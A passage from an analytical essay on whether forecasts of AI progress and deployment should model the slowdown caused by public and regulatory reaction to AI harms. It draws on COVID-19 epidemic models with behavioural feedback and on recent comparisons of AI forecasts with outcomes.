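The overall chance of a slowdown is the same in both rows, but fast growth without interruption has become much less likely. This method needs two judgements instead of one, and no model. It would suit forecasters such as the AI Futures Project, who already publish a conditional date. They would still have to decide how much more likely a slowdown is if AI spreads quickly, and past cases are only a rough guide.

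Forecasters who have a model can run it with and without the feedback, keeping everything else the same. Yuan and colleagues did this for insurance, and GATE's online version lets users save runs and compare them side by side.

The shortcut that Tebaldi and colleagues propose for climate models would make the first comparison easy. In the small model with K = 10, using the harm from the run without feedback gives 16.9 after five years, close to the true 17.3. After ten years it gives 32 instead of 50, because it keeps counting harm from AI use that never happened. The shortcut is therefore good enough for a forecast of a few years, but a forecast to 2036 needs the full feedback loop.

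## Would including the feedback make forecasts better?

Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic usually became more accurate when models included people's reactions to deaths. Nobody can run the same test on AI yet. Over the past 18 months, most AI forecasters expected too little progress, so adding a slowdown in response to harms would probably have made their forecasts worse. The answer also depends on the forecast's purpose, because a minister deciding whether to restrict AI needs a different kind of forecast from a utility deciding whether to build a power station.

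### When readers lose the condition

People who want forecasts to include reactions to AI harms argue that a conditional forecast can leave out the factor that matters most. If regulation delayed AI by 20 years, a forecast that AI would transform the economy by 2035 "without regulation" would be two decades off. They think such a delay is possible because governments already strictly control nuclear power and human cloning, and chip factories cost billions of dollars and are hard to hide. Governments can also act drastically when a threat seems big enough, as they did in 2020 when they told more than half of the world's population to stay at home.

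Others expect governments to do much less. Cars, electricity and computers spread with few rules at first, and almost every country let its pandemic measures lapse.

Even critics of conditional forecasts accept that they mislead nobody if the forecaster states the condition clearly, but many readers never see the condition. The title of Lifland and colleagues' November forecast left out the condition that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Two days later, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 also left it out of the headline of *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), which translates roughly as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind: super AI researcher may arrive next year". The article gives the condition only several paragraphs down.

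The same thing happened on a larger scale in March 2020, when Neil Ferguson's group at Imperial College London projected 550,000 COVID-19 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States. Reason, an American magazine, quoted the condition for these projections, the "(unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". A week after the report, Britain went into lockdown. Ferguson then told Parliament that he expected no more than 20,000 deaths, and several news stories reported that he had retracted his prediction.

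The Dispatch's *Did a British Scientist Retract His Prediction* explains that he hadn't. The original report had also projected 26,000 deaths or fewer if Britain took strict measures, and Britain had now taken them. (The new estimate was too low, since Britain passed 20,000 deaths about a month later.)

President Trump suggested that a U.S. death toll far below 2.2 million would prove his policies had worked. The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, objected that many people would have stayed at home even without any policy, so the toll would have been below 2.2 million anyway.

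An all-things-considered forecast would have avoided this problem, but Ferguson's group would have had to predict a lockdown that their own report helped to bring about. The British government also needed to know what would happen if it did nothing, and it couldn't have learned that from an all-things-considered forecast.

### Forecasts for people who can change the outcome

The invented forecaster gave a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows AI down, a 10% chance if somebody does, and a 45% chance overall. The 45% is of little use to a minister deciding whether to restrict AI training, because it includes a guess about what she will decide. She needs the 60% and the 10% to see what her decision would change.

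Sarma and colleagues similarly recommend asking how different investment, strategic or diplomatic choices would change the timeline. They think officials have made little use of forecasts partly because a figure such as "a 20 percent chance" doesn't show whether a particular action would change it. They also want governments to choose in advance which observations would make them reconsider, such as AI automating more than half of AI research.

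But the minister shouldn't leave out everyone else's reactions. If she does nothing, customers may still leave after an accident, and courts or other governments may still step in. Suppose there is a 20% chance that others slow AI down enough to matter. The chance of the milestone if she does nothing is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.50

Her restriction would therefore lower the chance from 50% to 10%, not from 60% to 10%. So a forecast for policy should hold fixed the decision its reader controls and include the reactions she doesn't control. Assuming "no deliberate slowdown" also holds fixed what every other government does.

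### Forecasts that change what they predict

The epidemiologist Alessandro Vespignani points out that rain falls whether or not people open umbrellas, but an epidemic spreads differently if people behave more carefully (Northeastern University, 2025). A published forecast can therefore change an epidemic, and it can also change AI. Sarma and colleagues call this reflexivity.

A forecast can help bring about what it predicts. Moore's Law is an example. It began as Gordon Moore's observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The industry put it into its planning documents, and companies worked to keep up with the predicted pace because they expected their rivals to. Moore called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy.

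A forecast can also make itself wrong, as the Imperial projection did by frightening a government into action. Some people worry that including feedback in AI forecasts would instead encourage inaction. Readers who learn that a public backlash will probably slow AI may decide they don't need to join it, and AI would then speed ahead.

The forecaster's numbers show how this could happen. Suppose governments pay attention to her, and the chance of a slowdown is always half of whatever probability she publishes. If she publishes 60% and they ignore her condition, the chance of a slowdown is 30%, and the true probability of the milestone is 45%. If she publishes 45% instead, governments relax, the chance of a slowdown drops to 22.5%, and the true probability rises to about 49%. The only figure that stays correct after she publishes it solves

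p = 0.6 − 0.5 × (p / 2)

which gives 48%. Complacency matters little here, since it moves the answer by only a few points. It would matter more if governments followed forecasts more closely, but nobody has measured how closely they do. The 60% figure avoids the problem entirely, because it describes only the case in which nobody slows AI down.

Forecasters could instead adjust or withhold their numbers to get a better reaction. *Predictions, Uncertainty, and Collective Epistemic Work* describes how Swedish health officials left deaths out of their COVID-19 projections, partly because they feared causing unnecessary alarm. They also left them out because deaths come weeks after infections and take time to register. A forecaster who hides an expected slowdown to keep people worried would be doing much the same, and readers who found out would have less reason to trust the next forecast.

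### What epidemic models show

Epidemics are the best available test of harm feedback. Some infections cause deaths, and the deaths make people more careful, which slows the spread. Researchers can compare thousands of dated forecasts with reliable counts of what happened next.

The standard model sorts people into those who can catch the disease, those who have caught it but can't yet pass it on, those who are infectious, and those who have recovered. With a fixed infection rate, the disease grows until it runs short of people to infect. Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, let the infection rate fall as people became more afraid:

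infection rate = β × w / (1 + αf)^γ

Here β is the rate with no precautions, w is the effect of the weather, and f is the risk people perceive, which follows recent deaths after a delay. α and γ set how strongly people react. When deaths rise, people take precautions, and infections fall, followed by deaths. People then relax, and another wave begins.

The model forecast weekly deaths up to 20 weeks ahead in 53 US states and territories, starting from 46 dates. With the feedback, it was more accurate than the median of a group that included 61 models submitted to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Without the feedback, it did worse than the median and worse than most of the individual models. Including the feedback improved accuracy more than allowing for the weather or restarting the model from the latest data did.

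Only one of the 61 models seems to have included this kind of feedback. In its main scenario, governments brought in restrictions when daily deaths passed eight per million people, much like the sudden halt in the small AI model. This one of the 61 was among the most accurate at longer range.

Rahmandad and colleagues acknowledge that they built their model after the fact and probably benefited from hindsight. A researcher who already knows that the epidemic came in waves will choose a formula that produces waves.

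In *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, Hong, Das and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison with hospital data from four states. In their model, people decide whether to take precautions by weighing the risk of infection against the inconvenience. They fitted it to 120 days of data and compared its forecasts with those of the same model without precautions. The table gives the typical error, in infected people per 10,000.

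| State | 60 days, no feedback | 60 days, feedback | 90 days, no feedback | 90 days, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 14.8 | 9.8 | 24.4 | 12.2 |
| Arizona | 11.6 | 5.1 | 26.7 | 15.6 |
| California | 7.5 | 3.9 | 16.3 | 11.2 |
| Colorado | 2.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

Including the feedback cut the forecast error by 31–56% in Texas, Arizona and California. In Colorado it made almost no difference at 60 days and made the forecast slightly worse at 90 days. Winter weather alone was enough to produce Colorado's next wave in the model, so including the feedback added little.

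How a model represents the reaction also matters. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) tested three models of behaviour in nine places, including London, Jakarta and Bogotá. It compared each model's errors in forecasting deaths over the next four weeks with those of a rule that deaths would stay at their latest level. A score of 1 means a model did no better than the rule, and lower scores are better.

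In the best model, which had a median score of 0.64, people moved between an ordinary group and a cautious one. The worst model, at 0.83, divided the infection rate by one plus a weighted sum of recent and past deaths, a formula with the same shape as the response function in the small AI model. In Rio de Janeiro, this model did worse than the simple rule.

The third model scored 0.67 without predicting how people would react. It used Google's data on people's movements to measure how careful they were, and assumed that this wouldn't change. So for forecasts a few weeks ahead, measuring people's current reaction worked almost as well as predicting their future one. The AI Futures Project does something similar when it extrapolates from Anthropic's recent progress, which already includes any effects of AI harms so far.

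Leaving out the reaction can also lead modellers to misjudge the disease itself. Pant, Lalovic and colleagues (2026), in *The paradox of neglecting changes in behavior*, fitted models to the first wave in 20 US locations. The model without a reaction underestimated how contagious the virus was, because it attributed the effect of people's caution to the virus itself. It also overestimated how many people would eventually be infected, because in that model the spread could stop only when too few people were left to infect. A forecaster who fitted a curve to AI adoption while customers were already resisting could likewise underestimate the demand for AI and overestimate its eventual use.

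### Why AI is harder

These results show that feedback can improve a forecast when the reaction is strong, quick and easy to measure. During the pandemic, people changed their behaviour within weeks, and health departments counted deaths every day. Hong and colleagues' 120 days of data covered a rise in infections and at least part of the response. Total AI use has never gone through a similar cycle of falling because of harm and then recovering.

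AI forecasters are therefore like epidemiologists in the first weeks of an outbreak. Gozzi and colleagues point out that behaviour has a negligible effect at that stage. In simulations, *Data-informed parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models* found that estimates of how people react are biased early in a pandemic, when forecasters most need them.

Including the feedback can make a forecast less accurate if its strength is badly estimated. In the small AI model, deployment after five years is 32 without feedback, 29.2 if people tolerate a lot of harm (K = 100) and 17.3 if they tolerate little (K = 10). If people are tolerant, a forecast that leaves out the feedback will be about 10% too high, while one that assumes K = 10 will be 41% too low. But if people are intolerant, the forecast that leaves it out will be 85% too high. Leaving out the feedback is safer only if the forecaster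 has good reason to expect a mild reaction.

AI forecasts also look much further ahead than epidemic forecasts. *Predictive performance of international COVID-19 mortality forecasting models* (Friedman, Liu and colleagues, 2021) compared seven models that covered many countries. For forecasts made in October 2020, the median error in total deaths grew from 1% one week ahead to 27% twelve weeks ahead. Rahmandad and colleagues' longest forecasts covered 20 weeks. Epidemic tests therefore give little evidence about whether a response function would still improve forecasts five years ahead.

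### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared AI forecasts from the past 18 months with what happened. Most predicted slower progress than occurred. In the table, FrontierMath is a benchmark of difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a benchmark of difficult programming.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
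|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
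| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| When AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Lowering these forecasts further to account for AI harms would have made all of them less accurate. If the superforecasters had taken another 10% off their revenue forecast, they would have predicted $81 billion. They were forecasting what would actually happen, so they may already have made some allowance for lawsuits and regulation, but nobody can tell how much.

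The main exceptions were the heads of AI companies, who were slightly too optimistic, and *AI 2027*. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised this to about 75%. Slowing the scenario down would have brought it closer to reality, but harm wasn't the reason progress fell short. For instance, the scenario had AI scoring 85% on a test of fixing software bugs by mid-2025, while the best system scored 74.5%, and that gap had nothing to do with lawsuits or angry voters.

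Even *AI 2027* underestimated revenue, which is closer to deployment. It forecast annual revenue of $38 billion for the leading company by September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

As with the IMF's growth forecasts, lowering a forecast helps only if it was too high, however sound the reason for lowering it. Todd's comparison is therefore a reason to expect faster progress, but it gives little evidence about how strongly people react to harm.

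The test is also small. Most of the questions concern capability, which harm affects slowly. Many of the errors arose because forecasters in early 2025 didn't know whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so several misses on related questions are closer to one piece of evidence than to several. Rahmandad and colleagues warn that even dozens of comparisons can mislead, and that reliable conclusions need thousands.

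The break-ins, the cancelled release and the White House accord all came after June 2026, so most of the 18 months had passed before the strongest reactions began. Epidemic models that left out people's reactions would also have scored well in early March 2020.

Todd's own forecast may turn out to be an exception. He expected the leading AI companies to reach $225 billion in annual revenue by the end of 2026, and thinks this may be too high. If it is, harm from AI could be part of the reason, but so could competition or overoptimism.

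### Which uses need it

Companies that build power stations, grids and chip factories need forecasts that include the feedback, because they commit money years before they know how much AI people will use. American utilities made costly errors in the 1970s, when demand grew much more slowly than they had planned for. Local opposition to data centres also affects where the electricity will be needed. A planner could run a model with and without the feedback, build enough capacity for the lower forecast, and secure land and permits for the higher one.

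Safety policy needs conditional forecasts. An official considering a restriction should compare what would happen with and without it, allowing for other people's reactions in both cases. A team preparing for dangerous AI should probably plan as if harms will not slow deployment, because preparing three years too early means spending some money sooner than necessary, while preparing three years too late means having nothing ready when the danger arrives. Governments still need a separate forecast of how people will react to harms, so they can draft a sensible law before an accident creates the demand for one.

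An investor needs an all-things-considered forecast, but how much it should allow for harm depends on what she buys and how long she holds it. Over six months, a small allowance for the whole industry is probably enough. Over several years, a disaster or a strict law could wipe out most of the sales she is paying for. Harm can also end one company's business while its rivals keep growing, as happened to Cruise. So investors mostly need forecasts that include the feedback for each company and give the chance of an industry-wide halt separately.

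Forecasts of economic growth over several decades need the feedback most, but it is also hardest to add to them. By 2050 there will have been time for accidents, elections, court rulings and lost investment to affect one another, and leaving them out means assuming that people will put up with any amount of harm for a quarter of a century. But a modeller has almost no evidence for choosing K or the delay over such a period. It would be most useful to publish several runs side by side, including one without feedback, as Tebaldi and colleagues propose for the climate. The runs may differ too much to date any event, but they would show which policies look good in all of them.
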